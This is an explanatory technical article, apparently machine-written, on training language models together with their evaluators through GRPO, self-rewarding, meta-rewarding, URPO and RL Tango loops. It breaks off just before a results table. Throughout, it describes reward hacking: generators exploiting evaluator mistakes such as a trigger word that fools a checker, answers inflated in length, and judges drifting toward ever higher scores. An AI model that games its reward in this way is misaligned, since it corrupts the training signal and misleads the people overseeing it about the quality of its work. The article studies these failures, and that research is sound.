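# Propose-evaluate-revise loops: training a language model together with its evaluator

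## How a generator and an evaluator are trained together

A propose-evaluate-revise loop is a way of training language models in which a generator proposes answers and an evaluator scores or criticises them. Technical papers often call the generator the policy. Two separate models can fill these roles, or one model can fill both under different prompts. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that better-scoring outputs become more likely. In co-training, the same training process also adjusts the evaluator's weights.

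An evaluator is useful because people cannot grade millions of proofs, programs or essays, and many tasks have no answer key. The evaluator can grade them all, but it makes mistakes, and the generator trains on those mistakes too. How well the training works therefore depends largely on whether the loop includes an outside check, meaning a source of truth that neither model produces, such as a known answer, the result of running code or an expert's grade.

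People use the terms for evaluators loosely. A verifier usually labels an answer right or wrong, a reward model outputs a number, and a critic writes comments. A judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests and code execution, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. It finds that systems with more reliable signals improve themselves more convincingly, though it describes this pattern only qualitatively.

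### Where the idea comes from

Training a scorer alongside the system it scores is older than language models. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions while a critic learns to predict how much reward will follow. The actor's update depends on whether an action did better or worse than the critic predicted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long a standard algorithm for tuning language models, has this structure. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes how PPO trains a "value model", typically about as large as the generator, alongside the generator. Such a critic's errors do less harm than a judge's because the critic only predicts the reward rather than deciding it. The critic still has to be updated as the generator changes. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) alternates one generator update with a few critic updates, each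 on fresh outputs that a task verifier has scored.

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train the generator and evaluator as opponents. The generator produces images, the evaluator (called a discriminator) tries to tell them from real ones, and each is rewarded when the other fails. The collection of real images gives the discriminator a true standard to judge against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for language models, called APO, which alternates between updating the language model and updating a reward model against it.

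The most direct predecessor of these loops is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the generator then trains to maximise the predicted preference score. To keep the generator near its starting point, training subtracts from that score a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on pairs of better and worse answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

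Human feedback also made reward hacking a familiar failure. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a generator under strong pressure to raise its score can find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, such as length or a confident tone. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving the term for cases where a rising measured reward makes true performance fall, and Wang and colleagues adopt their formal account.

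### One round

Many loops in current research use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One round with a trainable evaluator runs as follows.

1. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question.
2. The evaluator gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".
3. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
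4. The generator's weights change so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
5. The evaluator's weights change, on the basis of some reward or label of its own.

GRPO differs from PPO by comparing answers within a group. The average reward of the other answers replaces PPO's value model, which saves the memory and computation of training one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt, because an advantage has meaning only relative to the other answers. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. The standard version limits each update with the KL penalty and a cap on how much a single step can reinforce a change in an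 output's probability.

Most descriptions of GRPO omit step 5, but the original paper, *DeepSeekMath*, includes a version of it. After a block of generator updates, the paper's iterative variant builds a new training set for the reward model from the generator's latest samples, mixes in 10% of older data to prevent forgetting, and continues training the reward model. The generator then resumes training with the updated reward model.

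### Four answers and one mistake

For example, the generator might write four answers, A to D, of which only A is right. The evaluator accepts A but also mistakenly accepts B.

| Answer | Truth | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | accept | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | wrong | accept | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| C | wrong | reject | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
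| D | wrong | reject | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The average reward is ½ and the standard deviation is ½, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer B as strongly as the right answer A. The mistake also lowers A's advantage from 1.73 to 1, because A is no longer the only accepted answer. The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) flags as a source of variation. Dividing by three instead of four, for example, gives advantages of ±0.87. The same error would affect DPO. The two accepted and two rejected answers would form four training pairs, and half of them would teach the generator to prefer one wrong answer to another.

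Two rates describe the evaluator. Its true-positive rate, the share of right answers that it accepts, is 1. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 1/3. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the difference between the two, which statisticians call Youden's index J, governs what GRPO learns. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their idealised model

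dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive while the generator produces both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and the generator drifts if J is zero. In the example J is 2/3, so the generator improves on average despite B, at a little under three-fifths of the speed that a perfect evaluator would allow at that point. When p is exactly 1, it does not change, because training cannot reinforce right answers that the generator never produces.

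Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by corrupting the rewards of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as it learned to write Python. The experiments gave less support to their theory's prediction that noise changes only the speed of learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

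All of this assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that the evaluator accepted B because of its opening phrase. The generator can learn to write that phrase every time, and then the false-positive rate rises above 1/3 as training proceeds, and J falls. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks with a deliberately faulty checker. When the word "python" was enough to trigger a false acceptance, 0.6% of answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The generator did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this and similar work that an evaluator's error rate matters less than whether the generator can find and reproduce the error.

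### What the evaluator learns

If we know which of the four answers are correct, training the evaluator is straightforward. Three of its four verdicts are correct, so its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 1. If the algorithm treats the four verdicts as one group, accepting B gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the other verdicts gets +0.58. Training therefore makes the evaluator less likely to accept answers like B. *V1* (2026), a co-training method for code, similarly forms its groups from several verification prompts rather than from repeated verdicts on a single prompt.

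Raw accuracy is still a misleading reward. An evaluator that rejected all four answers would also score three out of four, but it would be useless because four equal rewards leave the generator with no advantages to learn from. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures evaluators by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. By this measure, the evaluator in the example scores 0.83 and the one that rejects everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

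Without the truth, nothing in the round shows that the verdict on B is a mistake. A designer could ask the evaluator to judge each answer several times and reward the verdicts that match the majority. If the evaluator accepts B four times out of five, this training pushes it towards accepting B every time, while the generator learns to write more answers like B. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, make the general point that rewards for self-consistency do not guarantee a better verifier.

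An evaluator can earn its reward in four main ways, which differ in how much outside truth they require:

- Agreeing with an outside check. The verdict has to match a known answer, a test result or an expert's grade. In the example the evaluator earns reward for A, C and D.
- Exposing a flaw. The evaluator earns reward for finding an error, for instance an input on which a program fails. It would earn nothing for B. Something has to confirm that the flaw is real, or inventing flaws becomes profitable.
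- Writing a critique that improves the next draft. If comments on C lead the generator to a right answer, the comments earn the credit. This moves the need for truth to the revised answer, which still needs a score.
- Agreeing with its own earlier judgments. This requires no outside information and, for the same reason, supplies none.

Some systems combine these approaches. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one set of weights serves as both generator and evaluator, and the evaluator trains on labelled examples together with replayed judgments of the model's own outputs. The labels alone were not enough. Because the two roles share weights, an update meant to improve the answers can also make the model more likely to output "yes" when grading them, which raises the reward without improving the answers. The method therefore also penalizes "yes" verdicts on items that fail.

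### Three set-ups that look alike

People use the same vocabulary of generators, critics and feedback for systems that differ in a basic respect: which weights change.

Some propose-evaluate-revise loops don't train either model. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a recipe for developers, has one call to a language model write a draft and another grade it, and repeats until the grade is "PASS". In its worked example, the task is to write a stack, a basic data structure, that can report its smallest element in constant time. The first draft worked, but the evaluator asked for error handling, type hints and documentation, and the second draft added them. The loop improves only that answer, so the model would start from the same place if given the task again. The extra pass doesn't always help, either. Huang and colleagues, whose result Chen and colleagues discuss, found that language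 models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes make it worse.

With a frozen evaluator, only the generator's weights change. In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept a frozen copy of the original model, asked it whether each new answer was correct, and used its replies as rewards. They froze the copy so that the meaning of the reward would not change during training. The models were very small by present standards, and their accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.23% to 37.09% without any labelled answers.

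A frozen evaluator can also be used in a loop of drafts and revisions. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a verifier, freezes it, and then trains a generator that repeatedly revises its answer using the verifier's feedback. The reward comes from checking the final answer against a known solution, not from the verifier. Final answers improved by 33% in relative terms. First drafts improved by roughly 30%, even though the generator had already stopped gaining from ordinary reinforcement learning, so its weights now held a skill it could use without the verifier's feedback.

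Co-training updates the weights of both the generator and the evaluator, or trains one shared set of weights in both roles. *V1* makes a clean comparison with ordinary training by fixing the total at eight samples per problem. The ordinary run uses all eight to write programs, while the co-training run uses four to write programs and four to judge them. Ground-truth tests are run to determine which programs are correct. The co-trained model performed better, and a longer run of the ordinary method with fewer samples did not outperform it.

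### Why train the evaluator at all

Freezing the evaluator is simpler and removes one source of instability. The main argument against it is that as the generator improves, its answers become different from those the evaluator learned from. *DeepSeekMath* introduces an iterative variant because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current generator as training progresses.

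Zhou and colleagues had the same evaluators judge mathematical answers from generators of different strengths. One evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the earlier formula, its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83, so J could be no higher than 0.17 on the stronger model's answers even if the evaluator accepted every right one. The reason seems to be that weak generators contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently to a wrong answer that looks sound. This is indirect evidence about loops, because it compares different generators rather than one generator at successive stages of training. But as a generator improves, its mistakes presumably also become harder to catch.

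Retraining the evaluator on the generator's current answers addresses the problem only if the new training data includes some ground truth. Wang and colleagues warn that two models adapting to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. They cite URPO, a method in which one model acts as both generator and evaluator. Purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable internal evaluator, and the method still needed human preference data.

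A more hopeful argument rests on the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at judging answers than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, illustrate it with a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" They distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, as when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, and an aesthetic one, as when readers recognise good prose they could not have written. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains why a gap is useful. Any evaluator can serve as a generator if it tests candidates until one passes, so the difference between the two is the computation needed for the search. Training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts can be seen as doing that computation in advance. Where no exact check exists, the same procedure raises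 the expected quality of an answer but does not guarantee that any particular answer is good.

The gap between judging and generating is hard to measure fairly. Pang and colleagues found that small models judged sentences about 15 percentage points more accurately than they wrote them, but random guessing would answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly and almost never produce an acceptable sentence. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers a better test. Human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and all three models judged their own steps correctly more often than they had produced correct ones. A model that approved every step would have been right only as often as its steps were correct, so the models were not simply approving their own work. On problems where most steps were wrong, however, rejecting every step would also have beaten the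 rate of correct production.

The gap is not universal. *Mind the Gap* (2024) used a single verification method on grade-school mathematics and found relative gaps ranging from +7.46% for one 7-billion-parameter model to −6.09% for the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. A negative gap means that selecting answers by the model's own evaluations made them worse. Liu and colleagues expect the gap to vary by subject too, with a large gap in mathematics problems, hardly any in correcting grammar, and possibly a reversed one in healthcare.

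When the generator and evaluator share weights, training the evaluator can improve the generator directly, as well as through more accurate rewards. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewarded a model only for checking its own answers. The model then generated answers about as well as one trained the standard way, with better reasoning traces.

The gap between a model's ability to evaluate and its ability to generate may not last. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight models from four families and tracked how well they could recognise and produce those facts as training went on. Every model could recognise a fact before it could produce it, and in most of them the gap then shrank as production caught up. The study tested recall under ordinary fine-tuning, not reasoning or training in a loop. Still, if something similar happens when a model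 learns from its own verdicts, each successful round reduces the advantage that made those verdicts useful for training.

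## Self-Rewarding Language Models: one model writes and judges

A frozen reward model cannot improve along with the generator. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that limit by using one model to both write answers and score them. They hoped that as the model got better at following instructions, it would also get better at scoring, since scoring an answer is itself an instruction-following task.

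The researchers, at Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight Meta model, and two small sets of examples drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set had 3,200 prompts with good answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of judging answers. Open Assistant includes human rankings of answers but no written evaluations, so the researchers had a preliminary version of the model write evaluations and kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the humans had. Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, M1.

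From then on, the model supplied its own rewards. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times, using a rubric that awards up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, and DPO trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Training on M1's 3,964 pairs produced M2, and training on M2's 6,942 pairs produced M3. The model therefore rewarded itself in two rounds. The paper counts three iterations because it includes the initial supervised training.

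| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used comparisons by Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of training. For the human evaluation, the authors themselves compared answers to only 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written them. They also found that the advantage over a supervised baseline grew from round to round.

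Answers more than doubled in length, and judges, including GPT-4, tend to prefer long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain and leave open whether reward hacking occurs in their set-up. The loop made the model write answers that its graders preferred, but tests with fixed answers gave little sign that it made the model more often correct. From M1 to M3, accuracy fell from 60.27% to 57.70% on grade-school mathematics and from 57.51% to 53.13% on a set of hard science questions, while accuracy on a broad test of knowledge stayed flat. The researchers attribute this to their training prompts, which had little to do with these tasks.

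### Where the better judging came from

After M1, the DPO pairs contained only answers, with no examples of judging. Training therefore did not reward accurate verdicts, and the model's later improvement as a judge was a by-product of training on answers.

The two rounds of self-reward improved the model's judging only slightly. Training on the 1,630 judging examples had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-reward added 3 points. The share of answers with full marks that were also the humans' favourite fell from 44.3% for M2 to 43.2% for M3.

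Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. Tied scores produce no training pairs, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The model still improved on the supervised baseline but ended far behind the main version. The accuracy of the system's scores therefore depends on a set of human rankings introduced only once, before the loop begins.

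### Meta-Rewarding: a judge of judgments

If the judge improves only as a side effect, the generator may soon have nothing left to learn from it, or may start to exploit its mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the judge too, by having the same model fill a third role, the meta-judge.

Meta-Rewarding Language Models uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one in the earlier work, and first trains it on that work's judging examples. In each round the model writes seven answers per prompt and eleven judgments per answer. To train the judge, the method takes the answer whose scores varied most and shows pairs of its judgments, in both orders, to a meta-judge, which is the same model with a prompt asking which judgment applies the rubric more accurately. A calculation like the Elo ratings in chess turns the results into a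 ranking, and the top and bottom judgments become a DPO pair. The evaluator is thus rewarded for writing judgments that the same model prefers, without any new information about the quality of the answers.

The researchers also changed how they choose the generator's pairs. Among the answers with scores near the top, they pick the shortest as the winner, and among those near the bottom, they pick the longest as the loser. This kept answers from getting much longer, with an average length of 1,943 characters before the loop and 2,003 after four rounds.

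On AlpacaEval 2, with a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. The self-rewarding method with the same kind of length control reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, a difference within the margins of error.

It is less clear that better judging produced the advantage. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. After round three the two methods were 0.6 points apart on AlpacaEval, and most of the final lead appeared in round four, when the researchers were not training the judge in either run.

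The earlier version of the paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), reports that the meta-judge increasingly preferred higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment appeared first, and the researchers say this bias held back further improvement in the third round.

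Agreement with human rankings followed the same pattern, rising from 62.8% for the original model to 66.6% after round two, then falling to 63.0% by round four. The researchers suspect that the model's own answers had become too unlike the human-written ones in the test. The method looks better when the judges are compared with GPT-4. On a fixed set of 170 answer pairs, excluding ties, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 59.5% of the time, against 53.1% for the self-rewarding judge and 56.5% for the original model. When each judge instead picked its own best and worst answers, the self-rewarding judge nearly matched the final judge by round four (78.4% against 79.3%), although its only training in judging came from the examples used before the loop began. A meta-judge with no outside check seems to have helped for two rounds and then passed its own biases to the judge.

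### URPO: outside labels in every batch

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, also use a single model, which they describe as both player and referee. Their main change is to keep feeding it outside labels throughout training. One GRPO process handles three kinds of data:

- Mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The model writes solutions, and fixed rules decide the reward.
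- Preference data, meaning answers that people or other AI systems have already ranked. The model scores the answers, and its reward depends on how well its order matches the known one.
- Open-ended prompts with no label. The model writes eight answers, reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them. Those scores become the answers' rewards.

For the preference data the reward is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

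τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four answers form six pairs. A referee that orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Scores range from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for a fully reversed order. Ties add nothing to the score, so the referee gains nothing by giving every answer the same mark. The judge in the first self-rewarding experiment tended to do this when it had no judging examples.

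Unlike Meta-Rewarding, this design rewards the referee only where a known ranking exists. On open-ended prompts, the referee's scores train the player, but the referee gets no reward for them. The researchers also leave out open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps, so that the model has some practice as a referee before its scores are used to train the player. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly uses reinforcement learning both to train a language model as a reward model and to train a generator on its rewards.

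The experiments compare URPO with a pipeline in which a separately trained, frozen reward model scores the open-ended answers. All the runs below start from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Frozen reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
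| URPO, all three kinds of data | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO without preference data | – | – | 62.39 |

The paper's summary puts the AlpacaEval score of 44.84 next to the RewardBench score of 85.15, but they come from different runs. The run that scored 85.15 had no open-ended prompts, so the model never rewarded its own answers, and its score doesn't show whether self-reward improves a judge. The score is evidence that solving checkable problems makes a model a better judge. This complements *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, where practice at judging, with labels from reference solutions, improved problem-solving.

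In the last row, the referee trained without preference data scored 62.39, only about 5 points better than the untrained model, even though the model was still training on mathematics and code with reliable rewards. Training with an outside check on those tasks evidently did not carry over to judging open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues base their warning about purely self-generated rewards on this result, though Lu and colleagues limit their conclusion to training that starts from a base model.

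URPO's advantage over a frozen reward model also varied. With Qwen3-8B, URPO scored about 2.5 points higher than the frozen-reward setup on AlpacaEval but no higher on average in mathematics. Training collapsed with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers switched to a version with extra training on reasoning data.

### The solver-verifier gap and the ceiling

All of these loops slow down at some point. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple mathematical account of why they slow down and where they stop, building on the generation-verification gap.

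Their loop is simpler than the ones above. A model writes 16 answers to a question and scores them. The method discards the low-scoring answers, keeps whichever remaining answer the model assigns the highest probability per token, and trains the model to imitate it. The theory uses two quantities. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its own answers. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same average over only the selected answers. Lower is better for both. "Verifier capability" here therefore means the quality of the selected answers, not how accurately the model judges.

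The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the central assumption is that the gap drives all improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts passes through the training data, and α, β, k and b are constants that researchers estimate from a training run. The solver learns faster than the verifier (α is greater than β), so the gap shrinks, and as it shrinks both improve more slowly. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving gives an exponential decay:

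G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

The gap starts at G₀ and settles at b/k, which need not be zero. The solver's final uncertainty, its ceiling in capability, is

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) · (G₀ − b/k)

As an invented example, say the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70, where lower is better, the gap settles at 6, and α is three times β. The usable part of the gap is 30 − 6 = 24. The solver improves by 1.5 × 24 = 36 and ends at 64, and the verifier improves by 0.5 × 24 = 12 and ends at 58. The solver ends better than the verifier started because the verifier also improved. The starting gap and the constants determine the end point, and further rounds only bring the model closer to it.

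One can predict the ceiling by fitting the curve to measurements from a run and calculating its limit. Sun and colleagues did this over ten passes with small models from the Phi and Llama families, mainly on mathematics. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Sun and colleagues propose fitting the curve to the first few passes to decide how long to train, but they fitted these curves to all ten passes, so the results do not test whether early passes can predict later ones.

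The equations also describe the curves but are not derived from how neural networks learn. They assume that the constants do not change and that the verifier starts ahead of the solver. *Mind the Gap* found models for which the second assumption fails.

A more serious problem is that, under the theory, lower uncertainty counts as progress even when accuracy falls. Training directly lowers the model's uncertainty about the answers it selects, so the procedure partly guarantees a smooth fall in uncertainty. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini, for example, went from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But for Phi-3.5-mini on the same problems, the relationship disappeared, and after several passes accuracy and uncertainty fell together. The researchers suspect that the model was selecting wrong answers it was confident about.

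*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a purer version of this process, in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer. Training then makes already probable answers more probable. This can help when the model's most probable answer tends to be right, and the paper cites experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But training uses no outside information, so it cannot correct a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability.

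Sun and colleagues also found that when the model had many attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved at least once fell slightly over training. Its answers had become more alike, which suggests that the gap shrinks because the verifier has less variety to choose from.

### What a little outside data does

In the theory, outside data raises the ceiling by improving the verifier. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the model's self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Their equations imply that the total amount of this data matters but its timing hardly does. They tested this by adding all of it at the start, spreading it evenly over ten passes, or holding it back until the eighth.

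| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement only | 45.08% | 88.53% | 49.16% | 88.66% |
| With outside data, average of the three schedules | 46.24% | 88.63% | 52.51% | 87.89% |
| Difference between best and worst schedule | 0.73 | 0.46 | 2.17 | 1.07 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, both models already scored close to DeepSeek-V3's own 91%. The results only roughly support the claim about timing. The one sizeable gain was for Llama on MATH, which scored 53.5% with the data added early and 51.3% with it added late, so timing accounted for about half of the gain.

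The results fit better with the idea that outside data helps only when it is better than what the model could select for itself. Before training, substituting DeepSeek-V3's answers made the selected answers more accurate in three of the four cases and less accurate in the fourth, Llama on GSM8K. That was also the only case in which the outside data made the final model worse.

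## RL Tango: a problem solver and a step checker trained in turns

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a simple program can check the generator's final answer, but not the steps that led to it. If a twelve-step solution first goes wrong at step seven and reaches the wrong answer, the whole solution gets a reward of 0, and training discourages the six sound steps along with the bad one. In *RL Tango*, Zha and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, the verifier, to judge each step of the generator's solution and then the whole solution. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, in turns, and the known answer helps determine the rewards of both.

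Researchers call an evaluator that scores individual steps a process reward model. Training one usually requires a label for every step, which is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used collection of step labels needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. Tango's verifier learns without step labels.

### What each model earns

The generator gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. It also gets a reward for each of the K steps in its solution. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, comments on each step, and marks it correct or incorrect. A step marked correct earns +1/K and one marked incorrect earns −1/K, so the step rewards for a solution add up to between −1 and 1.

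The algorithm computes two advantages. The outcome advantage is the ordinary GRPO one, based on final answers. For the step advantage, the algorithm pools the step rewards from all the solutions to that problem, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each step then receives the sum of its own normalised reward and those of all later steps. The final advantage blends the two:

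A = (1 − α) · A_outcome + α · A_step

With GRPO, the weight α starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.001. Zha and colleagues wanted the verifier to guide the generator early in training, while the generator is still exploring, and to have little influence later, when the generator might have learned to exploit it.

Suppose the verifier checks two four-step solutions to the same problem. It approves every step of the first, which is correct, and rejects the last two steps of the second, which is wrong.

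| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, step advantage | +2.31 | +1.73 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Right solution, blended (α = 0.1) | +1.13 | +1.07 | +1.02 | +0.96 |
| Wrong solution, step advantage | −2.31 | −2.89 | −3.46 | −1.73 |
| Wrong solution, blended (α = 0.1) | −1.13 | −1.19 | −1.25 | −1.07 |

Training most strongly discourages step 3 of the wrong solution, where the mistake begins. It also discourages the two correct steps before it, because each step's advantage includes the rewards for later steps. With α at 0.1, the verifier only slightly changes how strongly each step is discouraged. The verifier matters more when every solution to a problem is wrong. Plain GRPO then provides no training signal, but the verifier's step rewards can still provide one if they differ.

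Zha and colleagues divide by K so that the generator has no incentive to write more or fewer steps. The formula doesn't fully achieve this, because as written it favours putting the same reasoning into fewer steps. Suppose two solutions are both right and the verifier approves every step, but one has two steps and the other four. Their step rewards are ½ and ¼, and the mean over all six steps is ⅓. The shorter solution's rewards are above the mean and the longer one's are below it, so their opening steps get step advantages of +2.83 and −2.83.

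The small weight on step rewards limits the damage from such flaws. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes experiments that added step rewards to rewards for correct answers, with equal weight. Some of the results had to come from the last checkpoint before reward hacking began, and one of three runs with Qwen2.5-7B failed before saving a checkpoint.

The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict on a solution is right, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format, such as giving one judgment per step. The reward doesn't depend on whether those step judgments are correct. Zha and colleagues expected them to improve anyway, because checking the steps carefully helps the verifier reach the right verdict.

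One of the paper's examples shows that the verifier can make mistakes in checking steps and still earn the same reward as it would for a flawless check. The problem is to find how many integers n make √((log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3)) a real number. The generator took 17 steps to reach 1000, but the right answer is 901. The verifier approved the first ten steps, rejected the other seven and correctly rejected the solution. It caught some real sign errors, but it also rejected step 11 because it mistook a range of values of log n for a range of n, and it rejected step 13 while agreeing with that step's conclusion. Its own count left out two valid values, 1 and 100.

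### Three updates to one

The generator started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. It first learned to write in steps by imitating solutions from a larger model. The verifier started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which can read longer texts but is worse at mathematics than the generator's starting model. Training used 455,000 problems with known answers.

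1. The verifier trains alone for 40 updates, to learn the format and reach a reasonable accuracy before its judgments affect the generator.
2. The generator receives three updates. For each problem it writes five solutions, and the verifier checks each one once.
3. The verifier receives one update. The generator writes one solution per problem, the verifier checks it five times, and GRPO compares the five checks.
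4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the generator has had 200 updates.

Zha and colleagues chose the three-to-one ratio because the generator learns more slowly.

### When the verifier rejects everything

Early in training, the verifier learned to call every solution wrong. This was an easy way to earn reward because most of the generator's solutions were wrong, but it made the verifier's step judgments useless to the generator.

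GRPO makes this habit hard to unlearn. If the verifier checks a correct solution five times and rejects it every time, all five checks earn the same reward, so the verifier learns nothing from them. Training can reinforce acceptance only if the verifier sometimes accepts a correct solution.

To prevent the collapse, Zha and colleagues give more weight to the rarer class of solutions (right or wrong). They multiply each of the verifier's advantages by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in its class. With 80 wrong and 20 right solutions, a check of a right solution counts √(80/20) = 2 times as much as a check of a wrong one. The wrong solutions then have twice the total weight of the right ones, instead of four times. The factors use a running average of the counts, so they adjust as the generator improves and right solutions become more common.

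In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw a verifier collapse in the same way in a loop without known answers. They prevented it partly by training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

### Results against plain GRPO

Plain GRPO used the same starting generator and problems but rewarded only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with a single attempt.

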